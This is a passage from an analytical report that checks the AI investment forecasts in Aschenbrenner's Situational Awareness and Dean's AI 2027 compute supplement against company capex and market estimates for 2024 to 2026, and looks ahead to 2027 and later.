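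Commitments also change much faster than capex. Chang (2026) reported in *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion* that Alphabet's commitments were $811 billion at the end of June. They grew by about $113 billion in the next three months, while the company's capex was $51.4 billion.

Alphabet also has $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that have not started, and $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment. A guarantee costs Alphabet money only if the other party fails to pay.

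The five companies' combined commitments passed $3 trillion in October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count described in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Future leases make up $1.3 trillion and other orders $1.9 trillion. Some leases last 30 years, so a $30 billion lease might represent only $1 billion of rent a year. The count also includes some spending unrelated to data centres, such as content deals at Alphabet and Amazon.

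Adding these commitments to yearly capex would overstate AI investment several times over, because much of the equipment will appear in the companies' capex in later years and the owners of the leased buildings will record the construction costs. Similarly, R&D World points out that the $500 billion for Stargate, the data centre project of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, is a four-year commitment, not a yearly capex figure.

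### Three estimates for 2026

Published estimates of AI investment in 2026 run from about $500 billion to $1 trillion. Most of the disagreement comes from what they include.

| | Estimate for 2026 | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | $487 billion in April, $497 billion in July | AI servers and storage |
| Lee and Greenbaum | $765 billion | AI chips and servers, data centres and new power supply |
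| Goldman Sachs Research | About $1 trillion | Capex above 2022 levels at hyperscalers and other companies involved in AI |

IDC's figure is the narrowest. It covers hardware for AI work, including some servers without specialised AI chips, but no buildings or power. Servers make up nearly 98% of it. IDC raised the forecast by only $10 billion between April and July, but it still requires sales to accelerate sharply. IDC counted $89.7 billion in the first quarter, so the other three quarters need to average about $136 billion. Sales of servers with graphics chips, the largest part of the AI category, were only $87.4 billion in the second quarter, according to *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026). Hyperscaler spending makes a strong second half plausible. Fitzgerald's figures show the four companies' capex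 rising from about $133 billion in the first quarter to $172 billion in the second, and it passed $210 billion in the third.

Lee and Greenbaum start from analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's data centre sales. They assume that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on AI computing hardware, then add the data centres and power its chips would need. If Nvidia's share were 70%, the same method would give about $820 billion. The Nvidia forecasts date from early March, before Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had finished raising their spending plans for the year. Lee and Greenbaum present the result as a baseline for testing assumptions, not a forecast.

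A separate team at the same bank produced the Goldman Sachs Research figure. It started with a consensus estimate of $794 billion for hyperscaler capex, subtracted spending at the 2022 level, and added spending by other public and private companies around the world. If the 2022 level was close to the $157 billion spent in 2023, the additions come to about $360 billion. They appear to include more than buyers of AI chips, because the estimate covers "AI-exposed" Korean companies, probably memory-chip makers. A factory that makes AI memory is an investment in the AI industry, but the price of the memory already covers part of the factory's cost, so counting both would overstate spending on chips, data centres and power.

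Two cross-checks by the Goldman team support the $1 trillion total, one based on the profits of companies that supply the AI build-out and the other on government investment and trade data. Both gave about $1 trillion for the world and just under $600 billion for the United States. However, both methods could also include suppliers' factories, so they do not show which spending should count as AI investment.

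### Low, middle and high figures

There are two ways to estimate AI investment in all three years. The hardware method takes IDC's worldwide sales of AI servers and storage ($153 billion in 2024, $318 billion in 2025 and a forecast $497 billion in 2026) and divides them by 0.65 to add buildings. The capex method takes the AI part of the five companies' capex and divides it by their share of the world's AI capacity. That share is about 67% for 2024, between two of Epoch's estimates, and 71% for 2025 and 2026. The results, in billions of dollars, are:

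| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware method | 235 | 489 | 765 |
| Capex method | 237 | 490 | 1,011 |

The close match for 2024 and 2025 is partly luck, and both methods rely on Alphabet's 65% split. The Goldman team's running total is a separate check on that split. It puts AI investment at $1.8 trillion between 2022 and the end of 2026, which leaves about $800 billion for 2023 to 2025. The hardware method gives about $840 billion for those three years, but only $545 billion if buildings are excluded.

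For 2026, neither result is convincing on its own. If worldwide AI investment were $765 billion and the five companies accounted for 71% of it, they would spend about $270 billion on everything else. That would be nearly three times the $97 billion that the capex method gives for 2025, which is hard to believe after only one year. The capex method has the opposite weakness because it assumes that spending on everything else has not grown since 2024, despite Amazon's spending on warehouses. The middle figure for 2026 is therefore the average of the two results.

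The low and high figures come mostly from changing the cost of buildings in the hardware method. Lee and Greenbaum give about $10 million per megawatt for traditional cloud data centres and up to $20 million for new AI ones. Hardware is 72% of the total with the cheaper buildings and no spending on new power supply, but 53% with the more expensive buildings and new power supply. For 2026, the high figure comes from the capex method, which gives a higher result than the hardware method does even with the more expensive buildings.

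| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (provisional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 210 | 440 | 690 |
| Middle | 240 | 490 | 890 |
| High | 290 | 600 | 1,010 |
| Middle figure as a share of the five companies' capex | 94% | 110% | 109% |

Amounts are in billions of dollars, rounded to the nearest ten. The last row is directly comparable to a forecast's break-even share, which is the forecast divided by the five companies' capex. For example, a 2026 forecast equal to 80% of their capex would be well below the middle figure.

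Worldwide hardware sales make the high figure for 2026 look less likely than the middle one. Gartner (2026) puts spending on data centre systems for all purposes at $506 billion in 2025 and $822 billion in 2026. IDC's figure for AI hardware in 2025 is 63% of Gartner's total for that year. With the 65% split, AI hardware would be about 70% of Gartner's 2026 total under the middle figure and 80% under the high one. A rise from 63% to 80% in one year would be very fast, although Gartner and IDC may define their categories differently.

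The middle series grows by a factor of 2.04 in 2025 and 1.82 in 2026, while the five companies' capex grows by 1.74 and 1.83. AI investment grew faster than capex in 2025 because AI took a larger share of the companies' budgets. The 2026 factor for AI investment is less certain and could be as low as 1.57 if the low series is right in both years.

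## The path stated in Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner's figures for worldwide AI investment were too low for 2024 and 2025, and his figure for 2026 will almost certainly be too low. He put the 2026 total at about $500 billion, whereas the middle estimate is $890 billion. His growth rate was close, and most of the gap comes from his starting figure for 2024, which was too low.

The table in *Situational Awareness* covers every second year. The version below, in billions of dollars, adds the years between (in italics) by assuming steady growth.

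| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI investment | 150 | *274* | 500 | *1,000* | 2,000 | *4,000* | 8,000 |
| Growth factor | – | 1.83 | 1.83 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The added figure for 2027 is exactly $1 trillion, which agrees with the claim in Aschenbrenner's text.

*Situational Awareness* describes spending as doubling every year, but the figures in its table rise from $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, a factor of only 1.83 a year. Exact doubling from $150 billion would give $600 billion in 2026, while exact doubling to $500 billion would have started from $125 billion. Both starting points fall within the $100–200 billion range given for 2024, so the mismatch is probably just rounding.

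### From Nvidia's sales to a world total

Aschenbrenner estimated the 2024 figure in two ways. He started with Nvidia's annualized data centre sales, which had risen from about $14 billion to about $90 billion within a year. He expected them to soon reach $25 billion a quarter, or $100 billion a year. Chips account for only about half the cost of a data centre, so total spending had to be well above Nvidia's sales. In a footnote, he added that Nvidia receives slightly over 60% of the cost, including its networking equipment and excluding financing costs.

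Dividing $100 billion by 60% gives about $165 billion, and dividing it by 50% gives $200 billion. Neither figure includes Google's TPUs or other companies' chips. Aschenbrenner's inputs therefore implied a total in the upper half of his range or above it, although Nvidia's sales early in 2024 were still below the rate he used.

Situational Awareness also started from the capex of the largest technology companies. It forecast more than $50 billion each for Microsoft and Google in 2024, and more than $40 billion each for AWS and Meta. Not all of that was for AI, but it projected that the AI boom would raise their combined capex by $50–100 billion in a year, while they also moved money from other projects to AI. It then allowed for spending by other buyers, including a forecast $10 billion by Tesla.

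The increase was near the top of Aschenbrenner's forecast range. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' capex at $155 billion in 2023 and $251 billion in 2024, a rise of $96 billion. Aschenbrenner was also right that the companies were shifting existing budgets to AI.

Aschenbrenner gave less support for the annual doubling of investment. He estimated that the computing power of the largest training clusters was growing about threefold a year. He expected total investment to grow more slowly because those clusters would take a rising share of the world's chips, and he chose the rate by writing "let's say 2x/year". He expected AI revenue to grow fast enough to justify the spending, and his table also has columns for chips and electricity, but he did not derive the factor of two from any of these.

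Aschenbrenner compared his projection with a forecast from the chip company AMD, which expected the market for AI chips to reach $400 billion by 2027. He took this to imply more than $700 billion of total AI spending and called it "pretty close to my numbers". That was generous, as $700 billion is 30% below his own $1 trillion for the same year. He also mentioned reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was seeking up to $7 trillion for a computing project, but that sum was for the whole project, so it is little help in checking his yearly figures.

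### The score for 2024 to 2026

The table below compares the path with the previous section's estimates of worldwide AI investment, in billions of dollars. The lead uses Aschenbrenner's stated growth factor of 2.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (provisional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 150 | 274 | 500 |
| AI investment, middle estimate | 240 | 490 | 890 |
| Log error | −0.47 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Log error with the low estimate | −0.34 | −0.47 | −0.32 |
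| Log error with the high estimate | −0.66 | −0.78 | −0.70 |
| Lead in years, middle estimate | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Forecast growth factor | – | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| Actual growth factor, middle estimate | – | 2.04 | 1.82 |
| Break-even share of the five companies' capex | 59% | 62% | 61% |

The forecast in Situational Awareness was 38% too low in 2024 and 44% too low in 2025 and 2026. AI investment was about eight months ahead of the forecast path in 2024 and about ten months ahead in 2025 and 2026. Each lead would be about 15% longer if calculated with the slower growth at the start of the paper's table, a factor of 1.83 a year.

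Every forecast in the table is too low, even compared with the low estimates. The low estimate for 2024, $210 billion, is above the top of Aschenbrenner's range. His figure for the whole world was close to what the five companies alone spent on AI in 2024, which was about $159 billion, or 6% more than his figure.

### How the AI share could reverse the result

Excluding Oracle, the four companies expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026. Someone using only company accounts could conclude that Aschenbrenner's forecast for that year was too low or too high, depending on how much of that spending they attribute to AI.

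| AI share of the four's capex | AI investment ($ billion) | Log error | Lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 438 | +0.13 | −0.19 |
| 68% | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 548 | −0.09 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 730 | −0.38 | 0.55 |

If all $730 billion counts, spending is about half a year ahead of the path. If only 60% counts, and nobody else's spending does, it is about two months behind. Spending matches the path if 68% counts.

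Published estimates of the share have been close enough to 68% for this to matter. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) put it at roughly 75% for the five companies, or $450 billion of the $600 billion that forecasters then expected for 2026. That would have been $50 billion short of Aschenbrenner's $500 billion. The companies have since raised their expected spending to $815 billion, and the same 75% share of that is $611 billion, well above his figure.

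Amazon's capex includes spending on warehouses. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* puts the company's 2025 capex at $134.7 billion, of which $96.5 billion was for AWS. Excluding the other $38 billion from the four companies' total raises the 2025 break-even share, the share that AI must make up for spending to match the path, from 66% to 72%.

Even so, Aschenbrenner's table covers "total world AI investment", so the 60% case is not a realistic reading of the forecast. Adding 60% of Oracle's capex brings the total to $489 billion, and CoreWeave's planned spending alone would more than cover the remaining $11 billion. If CoreWeave, xAI and Chinese buyers together spend around $130 billion, the five companies would need to put only 45% of their capex into AI for the forecast to be exactly right. In 2024, AI servers alone took nearly that share of capex at the four companies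 other than Oracle.

Aschenbrenner's forecast explicitly included sites, buildings, cooling and power, so IDC's figures for AI servers and storage cover only part of what he was forecasting. The forecast closely matches those hardware figures, with log errors of −0.02 for 2024, −0.15 for 2025 and +0.01 for 2026.

### The right growth from a low start

Spending on Aschenbrenner's path grows by a factor of 3.3 between 2024 and 2026, which is between the growth in total capex and the growth in AI investment.

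| | 2024–2026 | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Capex of the four | 2.98 | 1.73 |
| Capex of all five | 3.18 | 1.78 |
| Aschenbrenner's path | 3.33 | 1.83 |
| AI investment, middle estimate | 3.71 | 1.93 |

The order reflects AI's growing share of the companies' budgets, but the differences are so small that accounting choices can remove them. For example, the five companies' capex also grew by a factor of about 3.3 if only cash purchases are counted.

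Log errors add up, so the 2026 error of −0.58 can be split into −0.47 from the 2024 starting figure and −0.11 from forecast growth that was slightly too slow. About four fifths of the miss therefore came from misjudging spending in 2024, the current year at the time. If Situational Awareness had started from the top of its 2024 range, $200 billion, and doubled it each year, its 2026 figure would have been $800 billion, only 10% below the middle estimate.

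Nvidia's later sales support a similar conclusion. Nvidia expected about $91 billion of revenue for the quarter ending in July 2026, according to AI to ROI (2026). That is 3.6 times the $25 billion a quarter that Aschenbrenner began with two years earlier, a growth factor of about 1.9 a year. Repeating his calculation with the new figure gives $610–730 billion of AI investment a year through Nvidia alone. The range is somewhat too high because the $91 billion includes products for other markets, but his method would now give well over $500 billion.

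### The company figures for 2024

Aschenbrenner gave each company's 2024 capex as a minimum, so the log errors below show how far each outcome was from that minimum. The outcome figures are from Fitzgerald, in billions of dollars.

| | Aschenbrenner | Outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50+ | 75.6 | −0.41 |
| Google | 50+ | 52.5 | −0.05 |
| AWS | 40+ | 53.3 | −0.29 |
| Meta | 40+ | 39.2 | +0.02 |
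| Total | 180+ | 220.6 | −0.20 |

Three of the four companies passed the minimum. Meta reported $39.23 billion and missed it by 2%.

The figure for Microsoft was the furthest off, partly because of accounting. Against Dean's lower total of $56 billion, the log error is only −0.11. But Aschenbrenner also had evidence for a higher number, since he noted that Microsoft's capex in a recent quarter was 79% higher than a year earlier. Applying that growth to the $41 billion Microsoft spent in 2023 gives about $73 billion, close to the outcome.

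*Situational Awareness* may have used "AWS" to mean all of Amazon, which spent $83.9 billion including finance leases, more than double the paper's minimum. If so, the AWS figure was its largest error.

### Earlier audits

Nathan Delisle checked the essay's numbers a year later, using public data up to June 2025. He doubled the $150 billion for 2024 to get a target of about $300 billion for 2025, slightly higher than the $274 billion implied by the table. He compared this with the spending plans of Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, which totaled about $320 billion. He acknowledged that some of this was not for AI, but thought spending by Tesla, ByteDance, xAI and national laboratories would probably make up the difference and put investment slightly ahead of the target.

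Delisle's verdict was right, but it depended heavily on a loose definition of AI investment. If AI's share of capex had stayed at its 2024 level of 62%, the $320 billion would have included only about $200 billion of AI investment. Other buyers would have had to supply $100 billion, and Delisle gave no figures for them. Microsoft's plan also covered the financial year ending in June 2025, so half of that period fell in 2024. The verdict held up because the four companies spent $410 billion, far more than they had planned.

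For *How did Leopold do?*, Harris (2026) asked Anthropic's model Claude to compare the main claims of *Situational Awareness* with the evidence available in March 2026, and had Google's Gemini criticise the results in two rounds. Harris wrote the prompts and worked on the framing and presentation, but describes the substantive analysis as Claude's. The analysis found that infrastructure investment was "tracking ahead" of the predictions, while AI revenue was behind. A commenter later pointed out Delisle's audit, which Harris said looked more careful and thorough.

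The conclusion about investment was less secure in March than it is now. The four companies were then planning to spend around $650 billion in 2026, and 77% of that would have had to go to AI to match the path. Excluding other buyers' spending, an AI share of 70% would have left investment behind the path in March but puts it slightly ahead under the October guidance.

Both audits count spending above the path in Aschenbrenner's favour. That is a fair answer to anyone who thought his numbers were fantastical, a reaction he anticipated in the essay. But spending above the path is still a forecasting error, and an audit that reports only its direction leaves out that his figure for 2025 was 44% too low.

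*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) reviews the evidence up to May 2026 and judges the essay's forecasts for technology and infrastructure unusually well calibrated. Dubach argues that total capex follows regular enough trends for forecasts tied to specific dates to work. He does not compare the spending table with company accounts. His evidence on the AI market is that AMD reaffirmed its $400 billion forecast and later raised it. He also says that readers of AMD's investor presentations and specialist chip research could have worked out most of the successful predictions.

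Dubach also raises a conflict of interest. Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund that profits from many of the trends he describes, which gives him a reason to talk up AI spending. However, the spending figures he published were too low.

### A trillion dollars by 2027

Aschenbrenner admitted that $1 trillion a year "seems outrageous". He put it at about 3% of GDP, compared with 0.4% for the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme in their peak years. He also cited a larger precedent, British railway investment, which from 1841 to 1850 totalled about 40% of one year's GDP. The same share of US GDP today would be about $11 trillion over a decade.

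In a *New Yorker* profile quoted in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026), Stephen Witt describes the prediction as a forecast that AI infrastructure spending would rival the US defence budget by 2027, and writes that this "has occurred". "Rival" is a vague test, however, and the middle estimate for 2026 is still $110 billion below the $1 trillion threshold in *Situational Awareness*.

The claim can arguably be judged early if it refers to the rate of spending rather than a calendar year's total. The five companies spent about $240 billion in their most recent quarter, or roughly $955 billion at an annual rate. If worldwide AI investment is about 109% of their capex, as in the middle estimate for 2026, it has just passed $1 trillion a year. Goldman Sachs Research, using a broader count, puts the 2026 total at about $1 trillion.

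For the calendar year 2027, the growth the claim needs depends on the 2026 estimate:

- **High estimate ($1,010 billion):** none, as investment has already passed the threshold.
- **Middle estimate ($890 billion):** 12%.
- **Low estimate ($690 billion):** 45%.

Based on forecasts for 2027, the first two cases appear to exceed the stated path comfortably, while the third is close to it. Strategists at Goldman Sachs expect the five companies to spend $1.2 trillion, compared with a consensus estimate of $1.1 trillion, according to الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027*. These figures imply growth of 47% and 35%. From the low estimate, AI investment would reach about $1.01 trillion at the faster rate and $930 billion at the slower one. Growth in AI's share of capex could make up the shortfall at the slower rate.

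Other forecasts point the same way. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) describes research by the credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings on the five companies and SpaceX. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the market research firm TrendForce expects more than $1.5 trillion of capex from nine cloud companies, the five plus ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. TrendForce also expects AI server sales to approach $920 billion. If servers are again 65% of total AI investment, that total would be about $1.4 trillion.

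Some of that growth would come from higher prices. TrendForce raised its growth forecast for the nine companies from 50% to 60%, mainly because servers cost more, components are in short supply and suppliers want payment in advance, according to 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026). Aschenbrenner made his claim in dollars, so this added spending would count towards it even though it buys no more computing power.

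The companies' guidance in early 2027 will give a first indication, and their full accounts for 2027 should be available by about February 2028. The worldwide total will take a little longer because it also depends on IDC's hardware figures for the last quarter. Only a sharp slowdown would be likely to prove the claim wrong.

### 2028 and 2030

It is too early to judge the 2028 and 2030 figures in Aschenbrenner's table, but the 2030 figure requires faster growth. Because spending is ahead of his path, AI investment could slow to 50% growth a year and still reach his $2 trillion in 2028. It would then have to double in both 2029 and 2030 to reach $8 trillion, for an average growth rate of 73% a year over the four years from 2026.

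Industry projections for 2030 are much lower than Aschenbrenner's. AMD now expects a $1 trillion market for computing hardware, according to Dubach. At the ratio Aschenbrenner applied to AMD's earlier forecast, that would mean about $1.75 trillion of total spending, less than a quarter of his figure. In May 2026, AI to ROI reported a projection of $3–4 trillion in hyperscaler capex, which is at most half of his figure.

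## The path modelled for AI 2027

Dean's forecast of worldwide spending on AI data centres, which accompanies *AI 2027*, was 12% too high for 2024 and 18% too low for 2025, and it looks about a third too low for 2026. Aschenbrenner's path had nearly the right growth rate but started too low. Dean, writing ten months later, started from a better figure but expected spending to grow by about 50% a year in 2025 and 2026. It has nearly doubled each year.

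### From chip output to dollars

Dean built the forecast from the supply of chips, so it depends on what manufacturers could make and what each chip would cost.

Dean began with chip efficiency. The performance of a given area of chip had improved 1.35-fold a year, and Nvidia's plans fitted this trend. He expected its Rubin chip to be six times as fast as the H100 but to use about 2.4 times as much silicon. Performance for a given area would therefore rise 2.5-fold over three years, or about 1.35-fold a year.

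Dean looked for production bottlenecks in the supply chain. Silicon wafers were plentiful. AI chips used at most 3% of the relevant production lines in 2023 at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, and would need no more than about 40% by 2027. The bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Capacity for both had grown about 2.5-fold in 2024, but TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix were planning for growth of only about 1.6-fold a year. Dean expected them to beat those plans and double their capacity each year. He then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, which gave production growth of about 1.65-fold a year.

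Together, the two rates imply that output measured in H100-equivalents (H100e) would grow about 2.2-fold a year. Dean's table converts this into dollars. The version below adds the product of chips and cost, the difference between that product and his total, and the growth factor.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area made (millions of H100-sized chips) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
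| Performance for a given area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chips made (millions of H100e) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Cost per H100e ($) | 50,000 | 40,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| *Chips × cost ($ billion)* | *100* | *200* | *275* | *500* | *900* |
| Total AI data centre spending ($ billion) | 110 | 270 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| *Difference ($ billion)* | *10* | *70* | *125* | *100* | *100* |
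| *Growth factor of total* | – | *2.45* | *1.48* | *1.50* | *1.67* |

### The gap between chips and total spending

Multiplying chips by cost gives less than Dean's total capital spending in every year. This seems odd at first, because he labels the cost row "total cost of ownership", which normally covers buildings and running costs as well as hardware. Epoch AI, for instance, includes electricity when it estimates the annual total cost of ownership of a large data centre. Running costs are not capex, so including them should have made the result higher than the capital spending total.

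Dean explains the gap in his footnotes. His cost row covers only servers and networking, while his spending row also includes cooling, power and the rest of the data centre. The difference is therefore his allowance for data centre infrastructure. Later in the supplement, he uses "cost of ownership" for individual chips in the same narrow sense, to mean the hardware price.

The footnote on total spending also mentions "energy", which could mean power equipment or electricity bills. The ambiguity hardly affects the result, because electricity would be only about 3% of Dean's $400 billion. He projected that AI data centres would need 15 gigawatts in 2025, and running them at full power all year would cost about $11 billion at the 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI uses.

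A bigger problem is that the allowance stops growing just as the model starts adding data centres much faster. The table below divides the allowance by the yearly increase in power demand that Dean projects.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance for infrastructure ($ billion) | 70 | 125 | 100 | 100 |
| Added power demand (gigawatts) | 4 | 6 | 14 | 33 |
| Implied cost per megawatt ($ million) | 17.5 | 21 | 7 | 3 |

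Lee and Greenbaum assume $15 million per megawatt for a data centre and another $2.5 million for new power supply. Dean's implied cost matches that total in 2024 and is slightly above it in 2025. Rounding in his table could explain why it is below the total in 2026, but not why it is only about a sixth of it in 2027.

If data centres cost $15 million per megawatt and Dean's hardware figures are unchanged, his totals would be about $710 billion for 2026 and $1.4 trillion for 2027. His chip and cost figures therefore imply more spending than the totals he published.

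### The 2024 figure

Dean's $270 billion for 2024 is more than the total capex that year of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta ($245 billion), or of those four plus Oracle ($256 billion). His figure is still possible because it covers the whole world. But probably only about 62% of the five companies' capex was for AI, so other buyers would have had to spend about $110 billion on AI. The middle estimate of worldwide AI investment, $240 billion, implies that other buyers spent about $80 billion.

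One cause may be a spending figure that included ordinary servers. In a footnote, Dean checks his chip count against $230 billion of global spending on "AI infrastructure" in 2024. This looks like the research firm Omdia's estimate of $229 billion, which covered the whole server market, according to TelecomTV's *Foxconn set to top 2024 server sales ranking* (2024). IDC counted $153 billion of AI servers and storage that year, while Dean's chip count and costs imply $200 billion of hardware.

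His figure for 2023, $110 billion, was closer. Extending the estimate based on IDC's hardware sales data back a year gives about $115 billion.

### The score for 2024 to 2026

The table below compares Dean's totals with the middle estimates of worldwide AI investment, in billions of dollars. Because his path grows unevenly, each lead is calculated from the growth rate in the part of the path where the outcome falls.

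| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (provisional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 270 | 400 | 600 |
| AI investment, middle estimate | 240 | 490 | 890 |
| Log error | +0.12 | −0.20 | −0.39 |
| Lead in years | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Forecast growth factor | 2.45 | 1.48 | 1.50 |
| Actual growth factor | – | 2.04 | 1.82 |
| Break-even share of the five companies' capex | 105% | 90% | 74% |

AI investment was less than two months behind the modelled path in 2024, six months ahead in 2025 and about nine months ahead in 2026. The AI Futures Project's own grading put compute growth in 2025 "mostly on pace", which understates how fast investment grew.

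The verdict for 2026 depends on what counts as AI investment, as these log errors show:

| AI investment counted as | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers and storage worldwide | +0.57 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| AI part of the five companies' capex | +0.53 | +0.14 | −0.18 |
| All of the five companies' capex | +0.05 | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Worldwide AI investment, low estimate | +0.25 | −0.10 | −0.14 |
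| Worldwide AI investment, middle estimate | +0.12 | −0.20 | −0.39 |
| Worldwide AI investment, high estimate | −0.07 | −0.41 | −0.52 |

Dean's forecast is too high in all three years only under the first definition, which is not a fair comparison because his total includes data centre infrastructure and IDC's does not. The three worldwide estimates match what he was forecasting, and his figures for 2025 and 2026 are below all three. The size of the 2026 shortfall is much less certain, ranging from 13% with the low estimate to 41% with the high one.

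Applying IEEE ComSoc's 75% AI share to the five companies' spending gives $611 billion for 2026, within 2% of Dean's forecast. This close match depends on a definition that leaves out every other buyer in the world.

### Why the growth was too slow

Dean forecast that spending would rise 1.5-fold from 2025 to 2026. The actual rise is about 1.82-fold on the middle estimates and 1.83-fold for the five companies' capex. The narrowest measures come closest to his forecast, with a rise of 1.57-fold on the low estimates and 1.56-fold in IDC's hardware figures, which include a forecast for 2026.

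The hardware part of Dean's model grows much faster than his total, from $275 billion in 2025 to $500 billion in 2026. This is a factor of 1.82, the same as in the middle estimates. The total grows more slowly only because the infrastructure allowance falls from $125 billion to $100 billion. If the allowance had kept its 2025 ratio to hardware, his 2026 forecast would have been about $727 billion and the log error would have stayed at −0.20, so the whole increase in the error between 2025 and 2026 comes from infrastructure.

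Other estimates of hardware spending in 2026 are very close to Dean's. IDC forecasts $497 billion, and Lee and Greenbaum's model includes $494 billion for computing hardware. Their model adds $271 billion for data centres and power, whereas Dean's adds $100 billion. Hardware spending will exceed all three estimates, at about $580 billion, if total AI investment reaches $890 billion and about 65% of it goes to hardware.

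The error in 2025 has a different cause. Dean expected chip output to grow 2.2-fold that year, but he also expected the cost of an H100e to fall by 37.5% as buyers moved to Nvidia's more efficient Blackwell chips. Together, these assumptions imply that hardware spending would rise by only 38%, but according to IDC it more than doubled.

Both assumptions lowered the forecast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that new computing capacity grew 2.7-fold in 2025. If hardware spending grew 2.08-fold, as in IDC's figures, the cost per H100e fell by about 23%. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the historical trend, in which chips' cost-effectiveness improves by about 30% a year, equivalent to a 23% fall in cost. The two errors were about equally important, but this split is approximate because Dean and Epoch AI convert chips to H100e differently.

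For 2027, Dean's total is $1 trillion, the same as Aschenbrenner's. Lee and Greenbaum's total is almost the same, at $1.01 trillion, but they divide it very differently. They put $661 billion into hardware and $350 billion into data centres and power, while Dean puts $900 billion into hardware and $100 billion into data centres and power. TrendForce's forecast of nearly $920 billion in AI server sales supports Dean's hardware figure. If that forecast is right, his total will be too low, because $100 billion would not pay for the data centres to house the servers.

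### The company projections for 2025

Dean separately forecast what individual companies would spend on AI servers in 2025. He multiplied each company's announced spending plan by the share he expected to go to AI servers, assuming that share would rise from its 2024 level. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| | Announced plan | Expected AI server share | Projected AI servers | Actual capex | Log error of plan |
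|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 80 | 70% | 56 | 118 | −0.39 |
| Google | 75 | 58% | 44 | 91 | −0.19 |
| Amazon | 100 | 48% | 48 | 128 | −0.25 |
| Meta | 65 | 54% | 35 | 72 | −0.10 |
| The four | 320 | 57% | 183 | 410 | −0.25 |

The four companies exceeded these plans by $90 billion, or 28%. Every company spent more than it had announced.

Microsoft accounts for $38 billion of the difference, much of it because the figures measure different things. Its $80 billion plan was for the financial year that ended in June 2025, but Dean used it for the calendar year. His 2024 figure for Microsoft also fits cash purchases, and its cash purchases in 2025 were only about $83 billion. Using that figure cuts the four companies' overshoot to about $54 billion.

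A forecast made this way inherits any error in the guidance. If a company spends 28% more than it planned and the forecaster has the AI share exactly right, the forecast will be 22% too low, however careful the work on the AI share. A second error can offset the first or make it worse:

**Forecast / outcome = (announced capex / actual capex) × (expected AI share / actual AI share)**

In this case, the second error probably made the projection more accurate. The earlier estimate of the five companies' AI investment in 2025, $348 billion, implies about $226 billion of hardware. Even if all of Oracle's capex was for AI, the other four companies spent about $203 billion of that hardware total, or just under 50% of their capex. Dean expected 57%. The share he expected was therefore about 16% too high, which partly offset a capex figure that was 22% too low, and his projection of $183 billion was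 only about 10% too low.

Guidance was also too low in early 2026. By October, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had raised the midpoint of their combined plans by 11%, according to Fitzgerald's tally. Two years of data is limited evidence, but it suggests treating early guidance as a low estimate rather than a central one.

This error does not affect Dean's worldwide total, because he calculated it from chip supply. But the two forecasts do not fit together well. In his company projections, which also include xAI, five buyers get 9.7 million of the 11 million H100e made in 2025, for $213 billion. That leaves 1.3 million H100e and $62 billion of hardware spending for everyone else, including Oracle, CoreWeave and every Chinese company. These buyers would be paying about $48,000 per H100e, more than twice the five buyers' average of $22,000.

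### Which companies were to gain

Dean also projected how each company's share of the world's AI computing capacity would change by the end of 2027. He expected Microsoft's to rise the most among the four largest cloud companies because of its relationship with OpenAI. So far, capex has mostly moved in the opposite direction:

| | Projected share of world capacity | Capex growth, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
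| Microsoft | 13% to 18% | 2.2-fold |
| Amazon | Slight rise to 18% | 2.8-fold |
| Google | 21% to 18% | 3.8-fold |
| Meta | 12% to 9% | 3.6-fold |
| Oracle | Part of "rest of the US", 18% to 9% | 7.7-fold |

The two companies Dean expected to gain share have grown more slowly than the four companies' average of 3.0-fold, and the two he expected to lose share have grown faster. Microsoft's accounting change in 2026 makes little difference, because its growth would have been about 2.4-fold without it. Dean thought revenue from Meta's AI models would be too weak to justify such heavy building in 2026 and 2027, but Meta expects to spend nearly twice as much in 2026 as in 2025.

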